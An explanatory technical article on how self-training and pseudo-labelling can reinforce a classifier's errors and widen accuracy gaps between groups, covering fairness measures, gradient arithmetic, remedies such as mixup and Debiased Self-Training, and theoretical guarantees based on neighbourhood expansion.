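# How self-training and pseudo-labelling amplify a classifier's errors and group disparities

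## Training on predicted labels, and how group gaps are measured

In self-training, a machine learning model learns partly from labels that it, or an earlier version of it, has predicted. Practitioners use it when they have plenty of data but know the correct labels for only a little of it. Self-training often raises average accuracy, but it can also entrench the model's mistakes, and most of the gain can go to groups the model already handled well.

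A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The loss measures how wrong the probabilities are. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. If the label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If the label is "fox", it is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the mean loss over the training examples. The calculation is the same wherever a label came from, so training pushes the classifier towards the given label even when that label is wrong.

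Ordinary (supervised) training requires people to label every example. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* that in scientific fields the annotators must be domain experts, so labelling is laborious and often prohibitively expensive. Unlabelled data costs far less. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a larger unlabelled one, and self-training is one of its oldest forms.

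### The basic loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, give the standard procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples and record its predictions.
3. Select some of those predictions, usually the most confident, and treat them as if they were true labels. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together.
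5. Repeat from step 2 until no unlabelled examples remain, or none passes the selection.

The retraining step minimises a loss with two main parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|\tilde{X}|}\sum_{(x,\tilde{y})\in \tilde{X}}\ell(h(x),\tilde{y})\;+\;\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Here S is the set of m labelled examples, X̃ the set of pseudo-labelled ones, h the classifier and ỹ a pseudo-label. The number γ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels, and the last term discourages needlessly complicated classifiers.

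Self-training uses only selected predictions because, according to Amini and colleagues, a classifier retrained on all of its own predictions at once would perform identically to the one that made them. Selection assumes that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes. If that holds, the confident predictions are mostly right, and training on them shifts the boundary into the sparse regions between clusters of data. The assumption may not hold, however. Amini and colleagues warn that the confidence scores can be biased because they come from a model fitted to a small labelled sample.

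The idea predates modern neural networks. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern, either from correct answers supplied by a teacher or from its own output. The machine converges to the optimal detector only with a teacher, though Scudder found that the "untaught" version performs almost as well in any practical case. In 1995 Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied self-training to words with two meanings. Out of 7,538 occurrences of "plant", 188 were first labelled using the seed words "life" and "manufacturing". A classifier trained on those 188 found further clues in neighbouring words ("species", "assembly"), tagged more occurrences, kept the tags above a probability threshold and trained again. Accuracy exceeded 96%.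 Yarowsky also used a check from outside the classifier. Because a word seldom changes its meaning within one document, the other tags in a document could override a stray one.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the method to deep neural networks for images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adding pseudo-labels to 100 labelled images cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 3,000 labelled images, the error fell from 3.72% to 2.80%, so the reduction was largest with the fewest labels. Lee recomputed every pseudo-label at each update of the network, whereas the procedure of Amini and colleagues removes an accepted example from the unlabelled pool and keeps its label. Lee also gave the pseudo-labels no weight early in training and then raised their weight slowly, because too high a weight disturbs learning even from the true labels.

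### Hard labels, soft labels and consistency

A hard label assigns an example to one class, so the second of three classes is written (0, 1, 0). A soft label gives a probability to every class, for instance (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). With a soft label y and predicted probabilities f, the cross-entropy is −Σ yᵢ ln fᵢ, which is smallest when f equals y.

Suppose a model outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for an image. If it then trains on the hard version of that output, the loss pushes the 0.6 towards 1, whether or not the second class is correct. This is one way a model can grow more confident in its own mistakes, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. If the model instead trains on its own unaltered soft output, the loss is already at its minimum and its weights don't change. A soft-label method therefore has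 to use different models to supply the label and learn from it, or give the two different inputs.

Researchers call the model that supplies the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. In self-training, the teacher is the student at an earlier stage. Arazo and colleagues describe a variant in which the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. In knowledge distillation, a large teacher usually trains a smaller student, and in other methods two models label data for each other.

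Consistency training makes altered copies of an unlabelled image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and penalises the model when its predictions for the copies differ. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, an early example, built its training targets from the network's outputs at different stages of training and under different alterations. The predictions should match because a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but they can match and still be wrong. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) show in *The Rich Get Richer* that consistency training amounts to learning from pseudo-labels, because the model's prediction for one copy serves as the label for another. When that prediction is wrong, the predictions for the copies converge on the wrong class.

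### Measuring gaps between groups

Lee's error rates are averages over all ten digits, and an average can improve while one group does badly. Group measures exist to catch this. Take a classifier that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, tested on 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and classifier predicts repayment | 45 | 12 |
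| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, but classifier predicts repayment | 5 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 76% |
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Group accuracy is the accuracy within each group, here 90% and 76%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these, 76%, while the average is 83%. If group B made up only 10 of 110 applicants, with the same error rates, the average would rise to about 89% but worst-group accuracy would stay at 76%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) treats worst-group accuracy as a guide to performance on data heavily skewed towards the hardest group.

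Real gaps can be much wider. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard image models on Waterbirds, which contains bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds and grouped by bird type and background. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, and worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. For classifying hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On their training images, the same models scored at least 99.9% even in the worst group. In self-training, the model labels images it has not trained on, so its pseudo-labels for the worst Waterbirds group would be closer to 60% accurate than 99.9%.

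Two further measures compare the kinds of prediction each group receives. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, define the demographic parity difference as the highest group rate of positive predictions minus the lowest, which in the table is 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission makes a similar comparison as a ratio, which here is 0.56, well below the required 0.8. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Those gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, so the difference is 0.30.

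Demographic parity and equalized odds can rank the same classifiers differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. A perfect classifier can also violate parity. In the table, perfect predictions would give positive rates of 0.50 and 0.20, which would raise the demographic parity difference from 0.22 to 0.30 while reducing the equalized odds difference to zero. A claim that self-training made a model fairer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

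Anyone who knows the group memberships can compute the demographic parity difference on unlabelled data, but accuracy and equalized odds require true labels. Pseudo-labels can't replace them, because a model scored against its own predictions gets 100% accuracy.

### Four outcomes and three baselines

Discussions of bias in self-training often conflate four different outcomes. If a starting model has 90% accuracy on group A and 70% on group B, a new student trained on that model's labels might also score 90% and 70%. The student has inherited the gap if it would have scored 90% and 80% when trained on human labels. The gap persists if it remains after retraining, whatever its origin. Scores of 93% and 73%, for example, are higher for both groups but still 20 points apart. At 96% and 72%, the gap has widened, although both groups still score higher than before. At 96% and 66%, accuracy on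 group B has fallen. If group A makes up nine tenths of the population, average accuracy in that last case still rises from 88% to 93%.

A widening gap and an absolute loss call for different responses. Abandoning self-training would lower both groups' accuracy in the 96/72 case but raise group B's in the 96/66 case. Zhu and colleagues found an example of each problem when they applied MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 25 labelled images per class, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. With 185 labels spread unevenly over the classes, accuracy on dogs fell. To compare such changes across groups, they introduced the benefit ratio, the share of the possible accuracy gain that a group obtains.

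Whether a gap between groups has widened can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If group A's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and group B's from 70% to 77%, the accuracy gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 18, but group B's error rate goes from three times group A's to 4.6 times.

Amplification also needs a stated baseline, and the literature uses three. One is the human-labelled data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that women were the cook in about 66% of the cooking images in a labelled training set, while the trained model predicted a woman in 84% of new cooking images. Across the activities they studied, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points. The study used no pseudo-labels, so a first model can exaggerate a pattern before any self-training begins. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic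 Study of Bias Amplification*, use a measure that is negative when predictions are less skewed than the labels and zero when they are equally skewed, so a model that scores zero has still reproduced the bias in full. A survey, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), likewise counts unequal prediction rates as amplification only if they differ from the rates in the training data.

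Another baseline is the starting model. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a study of gender classification from faces, refers to this baseline when it warns that standard pseudo-labelling amplifies a model's "initial bias". Zhu and colleagues use the remaining baseline, a model trained without the unlabelled data. This is often the same as the starting model, but not when the starting model was trained on a different dataset, or when "starting" means the previous round of a long self-training loop.

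The choice of baseline can determine whether a gap appears to have grown or shrunk. Suppose a student trained on the cooking predictions put women in the role of cook in 80% of images. That would be amplification relative to the human labels (66%) but a reduction relative to the starting model (84%). Mohammadshahi and Ioannou faced a similar choice in distillation, where the natural baselines are the teacher and an identical student trained without one. In one ImageNet experiment with 1,000 classes, they counted the classes whose accuracy, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed significantly between the distilled student and each baseline. They found 77 such classes when comparing with the student trained without a teacher and 314 when comparing with the teacher.

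## How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself, and how training can limit it

Confirmation bias begins with a single update to a model's parameters. The formula for that update shows how a mistake grows, and most remedies change one of the quantities in it.

### The gradient on one mistake

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so raising one logit raises the probability of that class and lowers the others. The gradient of the loss on a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as the logit rises. For cross-entropy with a label y it has a simple form:

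$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit and a positive one lowers it.

Take an unlabelled photograph of a dog, and a two-class model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The push on the mistaken class depends entirely on the label:

| Label used in training | Target for "cat" | Gradient on the "cat" logit |
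|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-label | 1 | −0.4 |
| The model's soft label, sharpened at temperature 0.5 | 0.692 | about −0.09 |
| The model's soft label, unaltered | 0.6 | 0 |
| True label | 0 | +0.6 |

Training on the hard pseudo-label makes the model more certain of "cat". If each step changed the logits by exactly the size of the gradient, the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.6 to 0.77 and then to 0.84. The gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain (at 0.95 it is only −0.05), because the loss on this photograph is close to zero. By then the model has learned the mistake, and the loss doesn't show that the label is wrong.

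Sharpening is a compromise between hard and soft labels. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared, so a prediction of 0.6 for "cat" gives a target of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692. If the label stayed fixed, "cat" would stop rising at 0.692. But many methods recompute the label as the model changes, so the target rises with the prediction and stays above it. Once "cat" reaches 0.64, the sharpened target is 0.76 and the push has grown from −0.09 to −0.12. A recomputed sharpened label therefore moves "cat" toward 1 as a hard label does, but more slowly, while an unaltered soft label leaves the mistake unchanged.

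A real network can't change its logits for one photograph alone, because all examples share the same parameters. Training it to label this dog "cat" also pushes similar dogs towards "cat", while correct labels on similar dogs pull this one back towards "dog". Under some conditions the correct labels fix the error, but when the pseudo-label is hard or sharpened, they have to outweigh its push towards "cat".

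### Why entropy minimisation has the same effect

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. Some semi-supervised methods add the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data to the loss. This rewards confidence equally for every class and uses no pseudo-label. For the dog photograph, the entropy gradient on the "cat" logit is about −0.10, almost the same as with the sharpened label.

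*Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) points out that a hard pseudo-label corresponds to a harsher quantity, min-entropy, −ln(max pᵢ). Its gradient on the "cat" logit is −0.4, the same as in the table. The two entropies differ most when the model is unsure. At a probability of 0.51, ordinary entropy gives a gradient of about −0.01 and min-entropy gives −0.49. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do not trust what you trust* that this is why early mistakes are so hard to undo. Most predictions are close to guesses at the start of training, and min-entropy pushes even those strongly towards certainty, whereas with ordinary entropy the true labels would dominate at that stage.

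FixMatch, a widely used method, takes a hard pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model on a heavily altered copy, provided the prediction clears a confidence threshold. When the two copies get different predictions, the loss is no longer min-entropy, which complicates Mishra and colleagues' argument. But they found that, after some iterations, the copies agreed for more than 80% of the unlabelled images that three such methods accepted. They also found that, for one class of a ten-class image set, the highest logits for wrong classes were about 7.5 in a model trained only on labelled images and nearly 12.5 after pseudo-labelling. They propose a penalty that keeps the logits of unlabelled examples from spreading too far apart.

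Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation both push a prediction towards the class to which the model already gives the highest probability. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves that one variant of pseudo-labelling produces exactly the same sequence of models as entropy minimisation. This equivalence can't be general, because *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) notes that pseudo-labelling has done less well on larger datasets.

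### When true labels are outnumbered

True labels supply the only push that depends on the right answer, so their weight in the loss matters. Arazo and colleagues write the loss, summed over all examples, as

$$\ell^*=N_l\,\bar{\ell}_l+N_u\,\bar{\ell}_u$$

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples and the barred terms are the average losses on each. With 500 labels among 45,000 training images, the unlabelled term has 89 times the weight of the labelled one. The network can reduce the total loss much further by fitting its pseudo-labels than by fitting the true labels.

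The same imbalance appears inside each mini-batch, the small random set of examples used for one parameter update. In a batch of 100 images, about one has a true label. If a fifth of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the batch contains about 20 false labels for that one true label. When the losses on labelled and pseudo-labelled examples are averaged separately, as in the formula from Amini and colleagues, the weight γ sets the balance between them instead of the number of examples.

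Having fewer labels also does harm by making the first pseudo-labels worse. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class but clearly worse with 2, so the bias appeared abruptly below some minimum number of labels. Most errors still present after the first 25 of 200 iterations remained at the end. Mixing in better pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm for five epochs (passes through the data) improved accuracy most when done at the very start.

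### Mixup and a minimum number of labelled examples

Arazo and colleagues showed that wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves in deep networks, and that fairly simple changes to training could limit the problem. They started with a deliberately plain method, in which a network trained for ten epochs on only the labelled images and then predicted soft labels for the rest. After that, it trained on all the images, and its latest predictions replaced the pseudo-labels at the end of each epoch.

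Even this plain version needed two extra terms in the loss. One penalises the network when its average prediction across all images is not spread equally over the classes. Without it, a network whose early predictions are mostly wrong can reduce the loss by putting every image in the same class. The other term penalises the entropy of each prediction, because soft labels alone gave the network too little guidance. This term pushes the network towards confident predictions, whether or not they are correct, even though the labels are soft.

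In their tests, this second term could have a strong effect. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and the study's two main remedies (described next) in use, the error was 13.68% at the chosen settings. Raising the entropy weight from 0.4 to 2 increased it to 25.92%. Also cutting the equal-share penalty from 0.8 to 0.1 increased it to 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

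The main remedy was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. It draws a random number δ between 0 and 1 and combines both the images and their labels:

$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q$$

When mixup blends 70% of an image labelled "cat" with 30% of one labelled "dog", the target for "cat" is 0.7. If the network gives the blend a "cat" probability of 0.6, the gradient is −0.1, whereas a hard "cat" label would have given −0.4. At a probability of 0.9, the gradient is +0.2, so training reduces the network's confidence. Mixup limits how certain the network can become of any label, which makes wrong pseudo-labels easier to overturn, although it doesn't identify them.

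The other remedy was to require at least k labelled images in every batch of 100, which meant showing the same labelled images repeatedly. With k = 16 and a fifth of the pseudo-labels wrong, each batch would have 16 labelled images and about 17 images with wrong pseudo-labels. Giving the labelled loss a larger weight would also counter the wrong pseudo-labels, but Arazo and colleagues preferred frequent corrections to occasional large ones.

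They measured the error on 5,000 held-out images, using a 13-layer network. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes:

| Validation error | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| With quota (k = 16) | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With mixup and quota | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

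With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup accounts for most of the reduction in error and the quota adds little. With 500 labels, neither is enough alone, but together they cut the error by almost three quarters. Plain pseudo-labelling with 500 labels may even have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the labels alone had a test error of 43.64%, but the comparison is loose because that network also had extra regularisation.

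Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it misclassified. In plain pseudo-labelling, this certainty rose steeply during training, which directly shows confirmation bias. Mixup reduced it. At 500 labels, adding the quota reduced it only slightly further, yet training succeeded only with the quota. Lower confidence in mistakes evidently isn't enough when there are too few true labels to correct them.

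More labelled images per batch did not always help. At k = 64, the CIFAR-100 error was 46.28%, higher than with mixup and no quota. The network's design also mattered. With 500 labels and both remedies, a 28-layer network had an error of 29.50% because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn the true labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 14.14% at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.3 the error was 30.56%. Adding random colour changes to dropout at 0.1 reduced the error further, to 10.94%.

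The study is limited as evidence about differences between groups because it reports only average error, not the error for each class, and concentrates on data in which every class is about equally common. The equal-share penalty assumes this balance, so on data where one class is rare, it would push the network to predict that class too often.

### Debiased Self-Training

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, measure bias as the share of each class that receives a wrong pseudo-label. They divide this bias by origin into data bias and training bias. Data bias is the error present before self-training, which comes from the particular labelled images and the network's initial parameters. Training bias is the error that self-training adds.

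To show data bias, they drew several sets of four labelled images per class from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on a class such as cattle could be very different from one set to the next. Changing how the network was pretrained also changed which classes it did well on. Whether a network starts out doing badly on a class is therefore partly chance, at least with so few labels.

Self-training then widened the gaps. With FixMatch, accuracy on some classes rose from 60% to 80%, while on others it fell from 15% to zero. Average accuracy still rose, from 48.2% with labels alone to 53.1%. Chen and colleagues call this widening gap the Matthew effect. It occurs because the gradient's −0.4 pushes mostly reinforce correct answers in classes where most pseudo-labels are right, but mostly reinforce errors in classes where most are wrong. Those errors then produce the next pseudo-labels.

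Their remedy for training bias is to keep pseudo-labels away from the part of the network that produces them. A deep classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. Debiased Self-Training uses two heads on one feature extractor:

1. The main head learns only from true labels, and its predictions on unlabelled images become the pseudo-labels.
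2. A second head, with its own parameters, learns from those pseudo-labels.
3. The feature extractor learns from both heads, so it still benefits from the unlabelled images.
4. After training, the second head is thrown away and the main head makes the predictions.

When a second head is trained on the pseudo-labels, a wrong pseudo-label changes that head's logits but not the main head's parameters. It can still distort the features the two heads share, so the separation is only partial. Methods that take pseudo-labels from a teacher, an averaged or earlier copy of the model, provide less separation because the student's head still trains on the teacher's mistakes.

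To reduce data bias, Chen and colleagues add a third head, which learns to classify the labelled images correctly while disagreeing with the current pseudo-labels on as many unlabelled images as possible. It estimates the worst classifier that self-training could produce without contradicting any known label. The feature extractor then learns to make even this head agree with the pseudo-labels, which moves unlabelled images away from the boundary between classes. The two steps alternate throughout training. Because the true labels of the unlabelled images are unknown, "worst" means furthest from the current pseudo-labels, so the estimate is only useful if most of those pseudo-labels are right.

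On CIFAR-100, with four labels per class and a pretrained network, the accuracies were:

| | All classes | Worst 20 classes | Worst 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| With separate head | 60.6% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| With separate head and worst-case estimate | 70.4% | 34.5% | 19.7% |

The separate head accounts for most of the improvement in the worst classes. The worst-case estimate raises the average by almost ten points but doesn't improve the worst ten classes. In a control experiment, two heads that supplied pseudo-labels to each other reached only 53.4%, which suggests that the separation matters, not just having a second head.

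FixMatch's pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on, ending below 60%, and after 5,000 iterations it had stopped predicting at least one class. With the full Debiased Self-Training method, pseudo-label accuracy stayed above 70%. The method's extra heads added about 7% to training time. Debiased Self-Training reduces the Matthew effect, but accuracy on the worst 20 classes was still half the average.

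### What work since 2025 has kept and revised

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still defines confirmation bias as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing a model's errors. Mixup is also still in use. *ADAPT* (2025), a malware detector that trains on its own predictions as malicious software changes, uses it to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

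Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *CalibrateMix*, object to choosing mixup pairs at random. Pseudo-labelled images usually outnumber labelled ones, so many random pairs blend two pseudo-labels, which may both be wrong. Even if 16 images in a batch of 100 have true labels, about 70% of random pairs contain no true label. On CIFAR-100, even the predictions that FixMatch made with over 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. *CalibrateMix* therefore blends pseudo-labelled images only with labelled ones, and pairs images that are easy for the model to classify with images that are hard. With 25 labels per class, this lowered FixMatch's error on CIFAR-100 by 1.54 percentage points and its average calibration gap by 8.51 points.

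Recent papers also still include limits on the share of pseudo-labels. *DualFete* (2025), on medical images, describes setting a minimum share of labelled data in each batch and within a single image. *AffordAny* (2026), which predicts how people can use objects in photographs, allows one pseudo-label per true label and gives the pseudo-labels about 5% of the usual weight. Using pseudo-labels more heavily improved one accuracy measure but distorted the predicted probabilities.

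*Should Pseudo-Labels Share Mini-Batches with Labeled Examples?* (Zhang and Virtanen, 2026) is the most direct recent test of such limits. Zhang and Virtanen studied sound classification with a fixed number of training steps, where each pseudo-labelled clip replaces a labelled one. Their method caps pseudo-labels at 40% of each batch and increases the weight of the remaining labelled clips to compensate. It ranked first of four training schemes in 202 of 240 comparisons, with a significant gain over labelled-only training in three of four settings. But they took their pseudo-labels from nearby labelled clips to stop the model's errors feeding back into its own training. The result therefore supports mixing the two kinds of label under a cap, but it is weaker evidence for doing so when a model labels its own data.

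Other researchers have adopted the separate head. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) builds on it to classify images from a new location, and *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a separate head for noisy labels. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) separate the whole network in *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student*. In their experiments, altering the training images more heavily reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.46% to 76.27%. When they repeated the heavier training with pseudo-labels recorded from the milder run, accuracy was 78.80%. So the network could learn from the more heavily altered images, but training on them had made its pseudo-labels worse.

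Their solution is an additional network, with its own parameters, that normally learns only from pseudo-labels. At regular intervals its parameters replace those of the main model, so the main model eventually takes on what that network learned from the pseudo-labels. Debiased Self-Training never copies the parameters of its second head into the main model.

Han and colleagues also challenge the idea that pseudo-labels dominate training when labels are scarce. With four labels per class, they found that early updates from the labelled images pointed consistently in one direction, while those from the unlabelled images were scattered. The network quickly fitted the few true labels (a loss of 0.04, against 1.64 on the unlabelled images) and stayed near that solution. This conflicts less with Arazo and colleagues' argument than it seems to, because Han's team gave the two losses equal weight,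 while Arazo's team considered a loss summed over examples, where pseudo-labels have most of the weight. Pseudo-labels can dominate training, and a network can also overfit the few labelled images. Repeating those images more often would be a poor way to reduce that overfitting.

A different approach estimates the damage from wrong pseudo-labels and subtracts it. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, have a fixed teacher label the labelled examples as well as the unlabelled ones, and train the student on

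$$L=L_{\text{true}}+\lambda\left(L_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{unlabelled}}-L_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

If the teacher calls 30% of dogs cats, the wrong pseudo-labels push unlabelled dogs towards "cat". The subtracted term pushes labelled dogs away from "cat" by the same amount on average, because the teacher makes the same mistakes on them. The two pushes therefore cancel on average, leaving the push from the true labels, which the unlabelled data make less noisy. This cancellation depends on the labelled and unlabelled data coming from the same population. The weight λ adjusts during training and shrinks when the teacher is poor.

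Shoham and colleagues tested this on an artificial prediction task with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, using a teacher that was accurate for four fifths of the population and biased for the rest. For that remaining fifth, ordinary pseudo-labelling gave larger errors than training on the 20 labels alone, and the corrected loss tended to give the smallest errors of all the methods. Ordinary pseudo-labelling also did worse than labelled-only training at estimating ages from photographs, with a teacher trained on few photographs of people under 30.

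Pretrained networks have changed the baseline for all these remedies. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared four semi-supervised methods with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, using large pretrained vision models and six harder datasets. Labelled-only training often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. Self-training still improved accuracy on most tasks when the pseudo-labels combined the predictions of several differently fine-tuned models, whose mistakes were less alike.

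## When imperfect labels still correct a classifier

Correct pseudo-labels on similar examples can outweigh a wrong one. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this happens. Its theorem is the strongest general argument for self-training, because it shows how a student can become more accurate than its teacher without new true labels.

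### How neighbours correct a label

The student in their analysis learns from a fixed teacher's pseudo-labels and is penalised for every example whose predicted class changes under some small alteration. Two examples are neighbours if such alterations can turn both into the same image. A student with no penalty therefore gives neighbours the same class.

The main assumption is called expansion. Let P(V) be the share of a class that lies in some set V, and N(V) the set together with all its neighbours. The class expands by a factor c if, for every V up to a certain size,

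$$P(N(V))\ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\}$$

With c = 6, the neighbours of any 5% of dog photographs must make up at least 30% of dog photographs. A class with a small isolated cluster fails this test, because the cluster has no neighbours outside itself.

Suppose the teacher labels 10 out of 100 dogs as cats, and a perfectly consistent student repeats 5 of those mistakes. The 5 photographs and their neighbours number at least 30, and the student labels them all as cats. The teacher mislabelled at most 10 of them, so the student contradicts at least 20 correct pseudo-labels. Correcting the 5 mistakes would contradict only 5 pseudo-labels, so the training loss is lower if the student corrects them.

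The argument runs out at 2 repeated mistakes, whose 12 neighbours could include all 10 of the teacher's mistakes and only 2 correct labels. A similar count allows at most 2 new mistakes, so the error falls from 10% to at most 4%. The general bound is

$$\text{Err(student)}\le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(teacher)}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where μ limits the share of examples so close to another class that an allowed alteration changes their true class. The teacher must mislabel less than a third of every class. Any set up to the size of the worst class's mistakes must expand more than threefold, and the c in the bound can't exceed 1 divided by the worst class's error. The theorem also assumes that training finds the student with the lowest possible loss.

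Expansion is a property of all the images that could occur, not of a training set, whose images are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for it using an image generator. They searched all the images the generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away.

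### Teacher errors of 10% and 40%

Suppose the teacher's error is 10% in every class for group A and 40% in every class for group B. If we treat each group as a separate dataset and set μ to zero, an expansion factor of 6 gives group A the 4% bound from the dog example. This factor is plausible at least for simple data, because Gaussian clusters with suitably wide neighbourhoods have it for sets of up to 16% of a class.

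The theorem doesn't apply to group B because the mislabelled 40% would have to expand to more than 120% of the class. Even with the largest possible c, 2.5, the formula gives 53%, which is worse than the teacher. Self-training could still improve on the teacher for group B, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A later theorem does cover group B. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides each class into subpopulations, such as breeds of dog. In each one, the teacher only has to choose the correct class more often than any other single class, by some margin γ. But the theorem also requires sets of up to half a subpopulation to expand, and the student to keep its inconsistent predictions within a strict limit. If the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population and such sets at least double, the error is at most 12μ/γ.

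In a two-class problem, γ is 0.8 for group A (90% minus 10%) and 0.2 for group B (60% minus 40%). If μ is 0.1%, the error bounds are 1.5% and 6%, well below the teacher's error rates of 10% and 40%. The gap between the bounds is 4.5 points, compared with 30 for the teacher. If the teacher's error is 50% or more, there is no positive margin and the guarantee doesn't apply. Small groups face another risk. Cai and colleagues note that some subpopulations may end up entirely mislabelled, because the theorem limits only their combined size.

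Their experiment shows how much neighbours can help. They trained a classifier on some subpopulations of 30 broad image classes and tested it on others, starting from pretrained features that place similar images close together. With labels from the training subpopulations only, accuracy was 91.9% on those subpopulations and 56.7% on the unseen ones. Adding FixMatch and unlabelled images lowered the first figure to 90.9% but raised the second to 72.6%, roughly halving the gap.

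A different experiment went the other way. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a crude rule as the teacher. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. Using machine-written paraphrases as neighbours, they estimated how far correctly labelled reviews reach into the mislabelled ones (a value of 1 means in full proportion):

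| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher error | 11% | 33% |
| Theoretical bound on student error | 5% | 37% |
| Student error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

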